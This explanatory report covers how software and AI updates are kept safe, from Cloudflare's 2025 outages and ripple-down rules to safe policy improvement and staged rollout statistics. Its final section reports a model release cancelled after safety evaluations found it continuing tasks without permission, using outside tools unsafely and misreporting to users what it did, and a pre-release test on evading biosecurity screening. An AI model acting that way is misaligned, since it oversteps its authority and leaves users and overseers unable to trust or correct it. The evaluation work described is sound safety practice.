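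Each of Cloudflare's firewall rules has a filter, which selects some requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules. The testing tool used a rule with this action in the main set to run a second set, which contained the test rules. To turn the tool off, the engineers used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that is causing trouble. They followed the standard procedure and had used the killswitch in several earlier incidents, but never on a rule with the action "execute".

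The killswitch worked as intended, and the servers skipped the test rules. But a later piece of code collected the results of all the rules, and for each rule with the action "execute", it needed a record of that rule's results. The servers had skipped a rule with that action, so there was no record. The code failed when it tried to use the missing record, and visitors got an error page.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal by 09:12, about 25 minutes after the trouble began. The failure affected only customers who used both the older version of Cloudflare's proxy and its standard set of firewall rules. Those customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

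The mistake in the results code had gone unnoticed for many years until disabling the rule triggered it. The newer proxy, which is written in Rust, a programming language with stricter checks, didn't have the mistake. Cloudflare notes that languages of this kind prevent such errors.

The engineers were right that turning off the test rules was harmless to the firewall's decisions. A sign check on the rules would not have caught the fault, which was in a program that handled them. Deleting the rule might even have been safer than disabling it. The code looked for missing results only because the disabled rule was still on the list, with its action marked "execute".

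Cloudflare planned to make its software handle such errors by returning to a known good state or letting traffic pass without a score. The blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) defends killswitches as useful for dealing with unexpected problems, but notes that every such safety feature adds complexity and can fail in new ways. A company that relies on deletion for safety therefore also has to test the deletion mechanism on every type of rule it might need to remove.

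### Checking the outcome instead of the edit

Allowing developers only to delete rules restricts the type of edit they can make, not its effect on the system's decisions. It therefore forbids many harmless changes and permits some harmful ones. A stronger approach is to compare the system's decisions before and after the change.

Burgstaller, Neumayr and colleagues (2018), in *Rule Module Inheritance with Modification Restrictions*, work out such an approach for a bank. The bank keeps its general loan rules in a parent module. Separate child modules for mortgages and private loans inherit these rules, and may remove some and add others. The bank can then restrict how each output may change. If an output is non-growable, the child module must never produce a case of it that the parent wouldn't produce from the same data. If it is non-shrinkable, the child must produce at least every case that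 the parent does. For an output p and every possible set of data d:

non-growable: p_child(d) ⊆ p_parent(d)

non-shrinkable: p_child(d) ⊇ p_parent(d)

The general rule rates an application as a good risk if the customer's security is worth more than 60% of the loan. Another rule rates an application as a bad risk if it is not a good risk. The bank makes "good risk" non-growable and "bad risk" non-shrinkable, so no child module can be more lenient than the parent.

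The mortgage module replaces the 60% rule with one that requires 80%. A customer who wants to borrow €100,000 against a property worth €70,000 is a good risk under the 60% rule but a bad one under the 80% rule. No application can change from a bad risk to a good one, so the change satisfies both restrictions. A deletion-only policy would still forbid it, because the developer has added a rule.

Another general rule lists loans of less than €10,000, which cost the bank more to handle than they are worth. The bank makes this list non-shrinkable. If updates could only delete rules, a developer could delete this one, which would empty the list. Burgstaller and colleagues' restriction would forbid that deletion but allow a child module to raise the limit to €12,000.

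Checking decisions is harder than checking edits. Burgstaller and colleagues expect that no program can always determine from the rules alone whether an output could grow or shrink, though they leave the proof for later. They suggest running the parent and child modules on the same data and comparing the results. This can show that a change breaks a restriction but can't prove that it doesn't, because an untested application might still come out differently. They built a prototype and ran it on the bank example, but had not yet evaluated the method in real use.

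Exact answers are possible if the rule language is simple enough. Li and colleagues studied trust management, in which several people or organizations each control part of an access policy. The policy assigns people to roles, such as "manager" or "has access". Nobody may add a statement that defines a growth-restricted role or remove one that defines a shrink-restricted role. All other roles can change in any way. An algorithm determines what could happen under any series of permitted changes.

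In their example, a company gives its managers access to a resource. Managers can pass this access on, but only to employees. Alice is a manager and has given access to Bob, a programmer. The company restricts most of these definitions, but its personnel department can still appoint new managers and programmers. Li and colleagues answer four questions about what could happen:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
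|---|---|---|
| Could Eve, a stranger, get access? | Yes | The personnel department could make her a manager |
| Will Alice always have access? | Yes | Nobody may remove the statements that give it to her |
| Will access always stay limited to Alice and Bob? | No | New managers would have it too |
| Will everyone with access always be an employee? | Yes | Managers are employees, and can pass access only to other employees |

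Eve could get access even though the access role is growth-restricted. The restriction prevents new statements about that role, but the role can still gain members through another role it includes. Restricting edits is therefore not enough by itself, and somebody has to work out the consequences of each restriction.

Allowing only deletions is the special case in which every role is growth-restricted and none is shrink-restricted. Nobody new could get access, but Alice could lose hers at any time.

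The algorithm relies on the same proof as the deletion-only regime, because the policy language has no negation. To find out who is certain to keep access, it removes every statement that anyone is allowed to remove and checks who still has access. Questions about particular people take reasonable time even for large policies. Checking whether everyone with access will always be an employee can take far longer, depending on which kinds of statement the policy uses.

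Some permission systems for AI agents also classify changes by their effect. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically applies a change if it only narrows the agent's allowed actions, but requires approval for any change that expands them.

### Why neural networks have no simple equivalent

A developer can't make a neural network safer in the same way by deleting some of its weights. Suppose a very small network approves a refund if this score is above zero:

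score = 2x₁ − 3x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if the request has a receipt, and x₂ is 1 if it comes from a repeat claimant. Otherwise they are 0. A repeat claimant with a receipt scores −1, so the network refuses the request. The second weight is negative and acts as a deny rule, so if a developer deletes it by setting it to zero, the same request scores 2 and the network approves it.

The proof would work for a network in which no input or weight is negative and every unit passes on a larger signal whenever it receives a larger one. Deleting a weight from such a network could never raise a score. But trained networks normally have both positive and negative weights, and a large network has many routes from any one weight to an answer. Some of these routes will usually raise the score and others lower it, so a sign check would nearly always indicate that deleting the weight could raise or lower the score.

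A further difficulty with language models is that making one answer less likely makes others more likely, because the model turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a model is about to choose between three words with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If a developer blocks the first word, the other two rise to 75% and 25%.

Developers can still use a deletion-only regime for the software around a model. If the harness blocks every tool that isn't on a list, removing a tool from the list can only reduce the set of tools the agent can use, but it may change how often the agent uses the others. An agent that loses its tool for deleting files, for example, might start deleting them through the command line. The proof still holds, because the agent could already do this, but the proof limits only which actions are possible, not how often the agent takes them.

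### What happens when deletion is the only repair

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, tested deletion as a way to repair ordinary programs. They first checked GenProg, RSRepair and AE, three systems meant to fix bugs automatically. Each system tries many changes to a faulty program until the program passes all its tests. The developers had reported that these systems fixed about half or more of the bugs they tried.

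Most of these repairs did not work. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program had finished without reporting an error, not whether its output was right. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts and reran the tests. Of the 181 repairs that then passed, 163 (90%) amounted to deleting part of the program.

They then built a simpler system, Kali, which can only remove things. It deletes a line or block of code, makes a program always take the same branch at a decision, or makes a function stop early. Kali did at least as well as the others:

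| System | Bugs tried | Reported as fixed | Passed the corrected tests | Correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Thirty-six of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did, so no system could be expected to fix them all. Even so, Kali found repairs that passed the tests for 27 bugs, and only three of those bugs were correctly fixed.

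Deletion often passed the tests because it removed the feature that was failing, and no other test used that feature. One repair left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, which handles images, a safety check that was in effect a deny rule was rejecting input it should have accepted. The automatic repairs removed the check and so reopened an old security hole that let attackers run their own code.

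When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the faults in GenProg's repairs and ran it again, it eventually found no repairs. The programmers who had fixed the same bugs usually changed the program's logic or added to it. Qi and colleagues recommend Kali mainly as a way to locate a bug, because the code it deletes is often the code that needs changing.

This seems to conflict with Purushothaman and Perry's finding that small deletions in telephone software caused no detectable errors. Their method could easily have missed bad deletions, but the deletions were also made for different reasons. The telephone engineers could add, edit or delete code, and presumably deleted it when they thought it was no longer needed, whereas Kali had to delete something whatever the problem was.

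Developers who could only delete rules would be in a position more like Kali's, although they would understand the program much better. They would have to use deletion for problems they would otherwise have solved with an edit, so their deletions would probably be riskier than those in the telephone data. Neither study measures how much riskier. A field study of the restriction's benefit would have to compare similar teams with and without it, and count the useful decisions each system lost as well as the harmful ones it gained.

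## Can a system be extended without disturbing what already works?

Developers who may only delete rules can't teach a system anything new. Two other approaches allow additions but restrict them. In ripple-down rules, people correct a hand-written rule system only by adding exceptions, while in safe policy improvement, an algorithm changes a learned policy only where it has enough data. Both approaches keep part of the old behavior fixed, including some of the old mistakes.

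### The trouble with GARVAN-ES1

GARVAN-ES1 was an expert system, a program that applies rules based on specialists' knowledge. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations of thyroid tests a year. By the end of the decade it had about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, and its developers could add only about two rules a day.

The work was difficult partly because it never finished. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, argues that a rule base may never stop changing, even in a stable field, and cites a project by Paul Compton in which there was "always one further important addition, one more significant and essential change".

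Compton and Jansen traced the maintenance problems to the way experts explain their decisions. Experts justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and the justification depends on what they are comparing the case with. For example, a doctor comparing a patient with a healthy person might say "her TSH is high, so her thyroid is probably underactive". (The body makes more of the hormone TSH when the thyroid is underactive.) If the comparison were with someone already on treatment, the doctor would mention the medicine. Each statement is accurate in its context, but an ordinary rule base applies it to every patient.

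### How ripple-down rules work

Compton and Jansen's solution was to store each rule together with its context. A ripple-down system starts with a default answer, and every rule can have a list of exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. The simplest version works like this:

1. The system tries the exceptions to the default answer in order, until the case meets the condition of one of them.
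2. That rule's answer replaces the default, and the system tries the rule's own exceptions in the same way.
3. When the case meets no further exception, the last rule whose condition it met supplies the answer.
4. If an expert disagrees with the answer, she adds a new exception at the end of that rule's list.
5. The new condition must be true of the case in front of her and false of the cornerstone case, the stored case that prompted the rule she is correcting.
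6. The system stores the new case as the cornerstone case of the new rule.

Nobody edits or deletes an existing rule.

In an invented example, a laboratory's system has one rule, which reports a possible underactive thyroid if TSH is high. The rule's cornerstone case is Anna, who has high TSH, a low level of thyroid hormone and no treatment. The system then makes the same comment about Ben, who has taken thyroxine, a replacement hormone, for three years. The pathologist wants to tell Ben's doctor that the dose may be too low. She chooses "takes thyroxine" as the condition for the new comment because it applies to Ben but not Anna. Ben's low hormone level wouldn't work because Anna has that too, and, as *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) explains, a feature that both cases share can't tell them apart on its own.

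A month later, the system reports that Carla's dose may be too low. Carla started thyroxine two weeks ago, and TSH takes about six weeks to settle. The pathologist compares her with Ben and adds a second exception, so the rules become:

- If TSH is high, report a possible underactive thyroid. (Anna)
  - Except if the patient takes thyroxine, report that the dose may be too low. (Ben)
    - Except if treatment began less than six weeks ago, report that it is too early to judge the dose. (Carla)

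The pathologist could correct Carla's report without thinking about Anna. Anna takes no thyroxine, so the system never tests the newest rule on her.

### What the check guarantees

Every stored case keeps the answer the expert gave it, however many exceptions people add. That is because a new exception can affect only cases that the corrected rule was answering, since other rules answer the rest. The only stored case that rule answers is its own cornerstone case, which the new exception's condition must exclude.

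For other patients, the guarantee is much weaker. A new exception can't affect patients the corrected rule doesn't cover, but the expert has checked only two of those it does. Suppose 1,000 patients a year get the comment that their dose may be too low, and the records of 120 of them show a start date within the past six weeks. If 100 of these really are new to treatment and 20 have taken thyroxine for years but recently changed pharmacies, Carla's rule corrects 100 comments and makes 20 correct ones wrong. That is a negative flip rate of 2%, which the check on Ben's case would not reveal.

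As a partial remedy, *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes warning the user whenever a case differs from those the system has seen before. Experts then don't need to write rules for combinations that rarely occur. But the warning wouldn't help the 20 patients if their records looked just like Carla's.

The guarantee also depends on the inputs keeping their meaning. If the laboratory starts reporting TSH in different units, every stored case will still pass, but the system will give wrong answers for new patients.

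### Use in pathology laboratories

When Compton and Jansen rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, they needed about 550 rules instead of 650, and the rules were simpler. The rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. A later system, PEIRS, added interpretations to chemical pathology reports. According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, it went into routine use with about 200 rules.

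The largest body of evidence comes from a commercial successor. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) describes a laboratory that added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, around 18 a day, while its system interpreted about 6 million cases. At six minutes each, the rules would have taken about 1,600 hours to add, less than half of one full-time job over the period.

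These totals are strong evidence that experts can keep extending a live system on this scale, but much weaker evidence that the system is accurate. Experts correct only the mistakes they notice, and one rule can correct thousands of later cases, so one new rule for every 375 cases doesn't mean that the system was wrong once in 375 cases. Measuring regressions would require running the old and new versions on the same reports and having a pathologist judge the differences.

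### Repetition and growth

Because each exception applies in only one place, experts may have to enter the same knowledge several times. The laboratory in the example might also comment on low TSH, which can mean that a dose of thyroxine is too high. Waiting six weeks is just as important there, but Carla's rule applies only to high TSH. Patients with low TSH would get premature comments until a pathologist noticed one and added the exception again.

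The rules also accumulate and get harder to read. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes a question-analysis system with exceptions nested five levels deep. The system checked one question against nine rules, including the default, before reaching an answer. To know when a deeply nested rule applies, a reader has to combine its condition with those of all the rules above it and check that no earlier exception applies.

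Defenders can reply that repeating a correction takes little time if a rule takes six minutes, and that experts can correct one case without reading the whole structure. The rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 also ended up smaller than the original, so in that system at least, simpler rules reduced the size more than repetition increased it. These are good replies about the experts' time, but patients can still get a wrong comment before somebody repeats the correction.

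Menzies cites machine learning experiments by Catlett in which further experience could require a large-scale reorganization of what a program had learned. Developers can't reorganize a system this way if they are only allowed to add exceptions. They can still rebuild the rules from time to time, as Compton and Jansen did, but then the structure no longer guarantees anything about the stored cases, so they have to rerun all of those cases.

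Ripple-down rules have still spread well beyond pathology. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) lists help desks, email sorting and robot football among their uses, and describes later versions that can reach several conclusions about one case.

### Changing a learned policy only where the data suffice

Many learned systems follow a policy, which gives the probability of taking each possible action in each situation, and have no rules to attach an exception to. Reinforcement learning can improve a policy using records of what happened under the old one. But the records may contain very few examples of some actions, so an action that worked the only time it was tried will look excellent.

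Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simple restriction known as SPIBB. They had in mind systems that are hard to correct quickly, such as software on many separate devices, or advice to farmers that takes years to prove right or wrong. Their algorithm counts how often the records contain each action a in each situation x. If the count N(x, a) is below a threshold N∧, the new policy must copy the old one:

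π_new(a|x) = π_old(a|x) if N(x, a) < N∧

The algorithm then gives all the remaining probability to whichever well-tested action looks best. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 20% | 20% |

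Action 4 looks best, but the algorithm is not allowed to use it more often than the old policy does. If all four estimates are right, the average value rises from 2.6 under the old policy to 3.0 under the new one, while always taking action 4 would have given 4.0. If action 4's recorded results were just luck and it is really worth 0, the old policy is worth 1.8, the new one 2.2, and always taking action 4 would give 0.

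This is stricter than training that reduces negative flips, which discourages departures from the old model but doesn't forbid them.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected total reward is no more than ζ below the old policy's, where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N∧) × ln(2SA·2^S / δ)] − g

S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and V the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term, g, is the improvement that the records seem to show. A higher threshold reduces the possible loss but means copying the old policy more often.

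This guarantee can be very weak. In one test, Laroche and colleagues used a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, γ = 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. With a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the first part of ζ is about 128, so the theorem allows a loss far greater than any that could occur. Reducing that part to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each move on each square.

Researchers therefore usually choose the threshold by hand, as Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) point out in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. In practice, the evidence for SPIBB is mostly experimental.

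The proof also requires a limited number of distinct situations, a known old policy, and records collected while that policy was in use. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) later relaxed the need to know the old policy by estimating it from the records, with little loss of performance. The world must also behave as it did when the records were made, so the guarantee doesn't cover drift.

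Even a tight guarantee would cover only the average, so an update that satisfies it could still cause negative flips.

### What happened in the experiments

In the grid test, an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite corner, but it moved in the direction it chose only 75% of the time. The old policy scored 0.4, and the best possible policy scored 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated new records and trained new policies 100,000 times, then looked at the average result and the worst 1% of runs.

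Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst runs were disastrous, sometimes even with a lot of data. The old policy took some actions so rarely that even large sets of records contained only one or two examples of them. SPIBB's worst runs were generally no worse than the old policy, except when the threshold was low and the records covered only ten trips. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe throughout and scored close to the best possible with plenty of data.

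The restriction was less useful when the old policy was bad. In randomly generated problems of this kind, ordinary learning was safe and performed better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious until it had more data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the sharp threshold with a limit that loosens gradually as uncertainty falls, which gave significantly better results.

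Laroche and colleagues also tried a neural network on a simulated helicopter, where the number of situations is unlimited and the theorem doesn't apply. Ordinary training made the helicopter fly worse. With approximate counts and a threshold of at least 8, SPIBB improved both average performance and performance in the worst 10% of runs.

### Later work on safe improvement

A new policy that copies the old one is only as safe as the old one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a shield, which blocks any action whose worst-case risk of leading to a known unsafe state is too high, even if the old policy took that action. In a maze where the agent must avoid two ghosts, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one. But someone has to specify which states are unsafe and which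 moves are possible.

Engelen and colleagues addressed the shortage of data by pooling records from different situations. For example, if the chance of slipping is the same on every square of a floor, their algorithm estimates it from the records of all the squares. In some tests this cut the amount of data needed by a factor of more than 100. However, a wrong estimate then affects many situations at once, and some of the worst runs were worse than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold reduced this problem.

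*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extended the theory to neural networks that continue to learn while in use, by keeping each new policy close to the current one. Its algorithm matched or beat strong competitors on a standard set of Atari games.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. A common way to improve a rented model is to have it write several answers and use the one that a scoring program rates highest. Generating more answers always raises the top score, but on school mathematics problems accuracy rose and then fell, because the selected answers were increasingly ones that the program had mistakenly rated too high. One of the paper's methods estimates how much each number of answers improves on a single answer, with a margin of error. If the estimated improvement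 is 3 points but the margin is 4, the developer stays with a single answer.

### Small losses that add up

Ripple-down rules protect the stored cases over any number of updates. SPIBB's guarantee covers only one update, so over a series of updates, each version could perform a little worse than the one before.

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem in systems that rewrite their own prompts. Suppose a company accepts a new prompt only if the average score rises and no task category falls by more than 5 points. If it compares each prompt with the previous one, one category could lose 50 points over ten updates that all pass the check. Comparing each prompt with the original limits the total loss to 5 points, plus an allowance for measurement error. A stricter version compares each category's score with its best so far.

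Hamm and Zhang had a small language model propose 50 prompt edits per run, and tested it on six categories of task. When they checked only the average score, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. None of these losses was still visible in the final prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed them, but users of a live product would have been given the worse versions in between. With a fixed comparison, no category fell that far in any of 30 runs.

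Comparing each prompt with the previous one also prevented such losses in all 15 runs, but each run accepted only about four edits. In simulations with 300 proposed edits and strong conflict between categories, 20% to 58% of runs using this check lost a category, compared with under 1% of runs using the fixed comparisons.

Protecting every category reduced the improvement. Keeping any prompt with a better average raised the score by 44 points. The gain fell to about 37 points when the prompt also had to stay close to the original's score in every category, and to 34 when it had to stay close to the best score so far. Requiring a full mathematical guarantee limits improvement far more. With 100 test questions per category, a new prompt had to beat the old one by 19 points on average, and only one edit was accepted in 18,000 simulated runs.

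### What each regime preserves

Ripple-down rules preserve exact answers to a list of particular cases but don't guarantee average performance. SPIBB limits the average loss, so individual cases can still get worse. A hospital that must never repeat a known mistake would find ripple-down rules more useful, while a company choosing which help article to show might care only about average performance.

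They also differ in how they treat rare situations. A pathologist can add an exception after seeing one unusual patient, because she supplies the reason herself. SPIBB needs more data. If a condition turns up once in 5,000 reports and the old policy gives the better comment half the time, collecting 20 examples of that comment would take about 200,000 reports. The large pathology laboratory would get through that many in a month, but at GARVAN-ES1's pace it would take 33 years. If the old policy never gives the better comment, the count stays at zero and SPIBB can never adopt it. SPIBB can therefore improve how a system chooses among its existing actions, but somebody has to add new actions another way.

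In common situations, SPIBB mostly has the advantage, because it can improve thousands of decisions in one update, whereas ripple-down rules depend on an expert noticing each kind of mistake. The expert's reason may also be wrong for patients she hasn't seen, and the method doesn't require a minimum number of past results before accepting her rule.

Both regimes can preserve answers that ought to change. If new medical guidance means that Ben should get a different comment, his stored case will keep the old one in place until a pathologist overrules it. SPIBB will keep copying an outdated choice as long as the records contain too few examples of a better one.

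## How far do testing, staged release and rollback limit the damage?

Most companies test a new version, release it to a small share of users first, and return to the old version if something breaks, rather than restricting what an update may change. These precautions work well against crashes, which monitoring software can count, but less well against small losses of quality. Rollback also can't undo what an agent has already done.

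### Which part of the harm each safeguard reduces

The expected harm from an update is the product of several quantities:

expected harm = p × s × N × t × h

Here p is the chance that the update contains a fault when it goes live, N is the number of users, s is the share of them who get the update, t is the number of hours until somebody reverses it, and h is the harm per hour to each exposed user.

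Suppose an assistant has 1 million users, and 5% of its updates contain a fault that wastes one minute of each user's time per hour. If every update goes to everyone at once and engineers take 10 hours to reverse a bad one, the expected harm is 500,000 wasted minutes per update. Each safeguard in the table changes one term:

| Safeguard | Term it reduces | Change | Expected harm (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
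| None | – | – | 500,000 |
| Tests that catch half of all faults before release | p | 5% to 2.5% | 250,000 |
| A first stage that reveals every fault | s | 100% to 1% | 5,000 |
| Automatic rollback | t | 10 hours to 1 | 50,000 |
| A fallback that keeps the product partly working | h | 60 seconds to 30 | 250,000 |

Staged release looks by far the best in the table, but only because its figure is based on the assumption that the first stage reveals every fault. If it reveals only half of them, the rest reach all users, and the expected harm is 252,500 minutes. Shrinking the first group from 1% of users to 0.1% would then save only 2,250 minutes, and the smaller group would probably reveal fewer faults. A company therefore reduces harm more by detecting more of the faults in the first group than by making that group very small.

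Multiplying averages can also understate an update's risk, because the terms tend to rise together. The faults that are hardest to notice tend to get past the tests, reach the most users and last the longest, as the bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning did.

### Why crashes are easier to catch

Suppose an update makes a service crash on 1 request in 10,000. If requests are independent, the chance of at least one crash in n trial requests is

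1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a crash, the chance of seeing at least one crash is about 63% after 10,000 requests and 95% after 30,000. A service that receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version would test it on 10,000 requests a day, so the crash would probably appear on the first day and almost certainly within a few days.

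Now suppose an update lowers an assistant's success rate from 60% to 57%. The number of independent tasks needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The result is about 4,200 tasks per version. A fall of one point would take about 38,000.

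The loss of quality takes fewer requests to detect than the crash (4,200 compared with 10,000), but it affects 300 times as large a share of requests. A crash that hit 3% of requests would have a 95% chance of appearing within 100 of them. The crash is easier to notice because the old version never crashed in that way, whereas it already failed on 40% of tasks and the new failures look like the old ones. Crashes are also hard to detect when they resemble existing errors. If 1 request in 1,000 already failed with the same message, detecting an extra 1 in 10,000 would take about 1.6 million requests per version.

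Servers record crashes automatically, but somebody has to judge whether an answer was good. If one user in 100 rates an answer, collecting 4,200 ratings takes 420,000 requests, and those users may not be typical. Engineers learn much less from 50 messages in one long session than from 50 separate tasks, because an early mistake can spoil all the later answers in the session.

Testing before release has one statistical advantage over live traffic, because both versions can attempt the same tasks. If their results differ on only 10% of tasks, about 900 tasks are enough to detect the 3-point fall. But the test tasks have to be chosen to resemble what users do, while live traffic is already made up of real use.

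### Deciding when to widen a release

Engineers want to stop a bad release as soon as possible, so they check the results repeatedly. But an ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look at the data. If one look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten evenly spaced looks as the data accumulate raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes one that Netflix uses to monitor new software continuously and stop a trial automatically. It compares the whole range of results, not just the average, which matters if, for example, an update doubles the loading time for 2% of viewers and slightly shortens it for everyone else. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu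 and Deb, 2019) combines a sequential test at Uber with an algorithm that determines when to move to a larger group, so that good features aren't delayed until a person approves each stage.

False alarms are a problem even with good statistics. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes health checks that compare users who have an update with users who don't, to determine whether each phase of a release may proceed. Meta tracks each check's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, and its recall, the share of real problems it detects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 releases are faulty, and a check stops 18 of them along with 5% of the good ones. That is 49 good releases stopped, so only 27% of the check's alarms are real. Engineers who learn that most alarms are false may start to override them.

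Testing a change can also cause harm. *FIRE* (2026) examines a platform that tests unreleased changes by replaying live traffic. The replayed traffic can affect other services that the tested program calls. For instance, a test copy of a travel assistant might book a second ticket for a real customer. The platform isolates some of these services, monitors others, and limits how many machines the replayed traffic can reach.

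Staged release of a retrained model is even harder when the incoming data is changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that drift may affect the data used for comparison during the trial and may already have corrupted the new model. If a fraud model trains during a week when thieves are testing stolen cards, it may learn that their purchases are normal. The paper treats the length of the trial and the loss that triggers a rollback as questions to settle by experiment, because the usual rules come from ordinary software.

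### Cloudflare's plan

Before its outages of November and December 2025, Cloudflare released new software in stages. Each version went first to employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. But changes to settings could reach 90% of servers within seconds, and both outages began with such a change. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan from 19 December, the company would release settings as carefully as code by the end of March 2026.

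Under this plan, the team responsible for a service must define in advance which measurements indicate success or failure, how the release will widen, and what to do if it goes wrong. The system then checks the measurements at each step and automatically starts a rollback if a step fails. This reduces the share of customers exposed to a faulty update and the time it takes to reverse it.

The plan also aimed to reduce the harm from faults that get through. In November, Cloudflare's proxy could have used a safe default instead of crashing, which would have kept websites up with less accurate bot detection.

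Cloudflare also aimed to speed up repairs. Rollback is fast only if the people and tools that perform it don't depend on the systems that failed. During the outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed, and some internal systems were down too. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare product that had failed.

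On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work described in *Code Orange* (2026). This includes a new system, Snapstone, which packages a change to settings and releases it gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Most of Cloudflare's internal changes to settings no longer reach the whole network at once. If a program can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good file, it either lets traffic through with reduced protection or stops it, depending on which is less harmful for that product.

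Cloudflare also created backup access to 18 important services and practiced using it in a drill with more than 200 people. It divided the service that runs customers' programs into separate copies for different groups of customers, and now updates the copy for free customers first. That service had more than 50 releases in one week of April, so updates can evidently be both staged and frequent.

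The December outage affected 28% of Cloudflare's traffic for about 25 minutes, which is equivalent to losing all traffic for 7 minutes. If the change had reached only 1% of the affected traffic, the equivalent loss would have been about 4 seconds.

That calculation assumes the first stage would have exposed the fault. The December fault affected only customers with a particular combination of proxy and firewall rules, so it could have gone unnoticed in a first group with few such customers. A company also has to stage the files its systems generate, like the ones that caused the November outage, not just its engineers' changes.

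Staging also delays good changes, such as the protection against the React security hole that Cloudflare was hurrying to release in December. If a patch reaches users at a steady rate over 24 hours, the average user waits 12 hours for protection. Cloudflare considers instant changes often useful but rarely necessary. That seems reasonable, though an attack already under way is probably an exception.

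### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing can also lead a company to drop an update entirely. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but news of its cancellation came on 28 September. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authority and the other whether it accurately told users what it had done.

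*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s description of a model that would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Such behavior can do harm for longer if the agent also gives the user a false report of what it did, because the user may not realize that there is anything to reverse.

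The model had improved in another way, by becoming less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a tradeoff between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from being lazy. Training a model to persist when it meets obstacles could plausibly also teach it to get around those that are there for a reason, such as a request for approval.

The cancellation is good evidence that a test can stop a regression before it reaches any customer. OpenAI had evaluations for these behaviors, whereas in April 2025 none of the tests it required for GPT-4o measured sycophancy. But the press reports include no scores, so the harm prevented is hard to estimate.

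Outside testers also found a regression in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, before OpenAI released it on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help people evade the screening meant to prevent biological misuse. With OpenAI's separate safety filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI provided updated variants a week later. The one without the filters refused every request in the test. Variants with all the normal safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would probably have protected users even if the testers had missed the regression.

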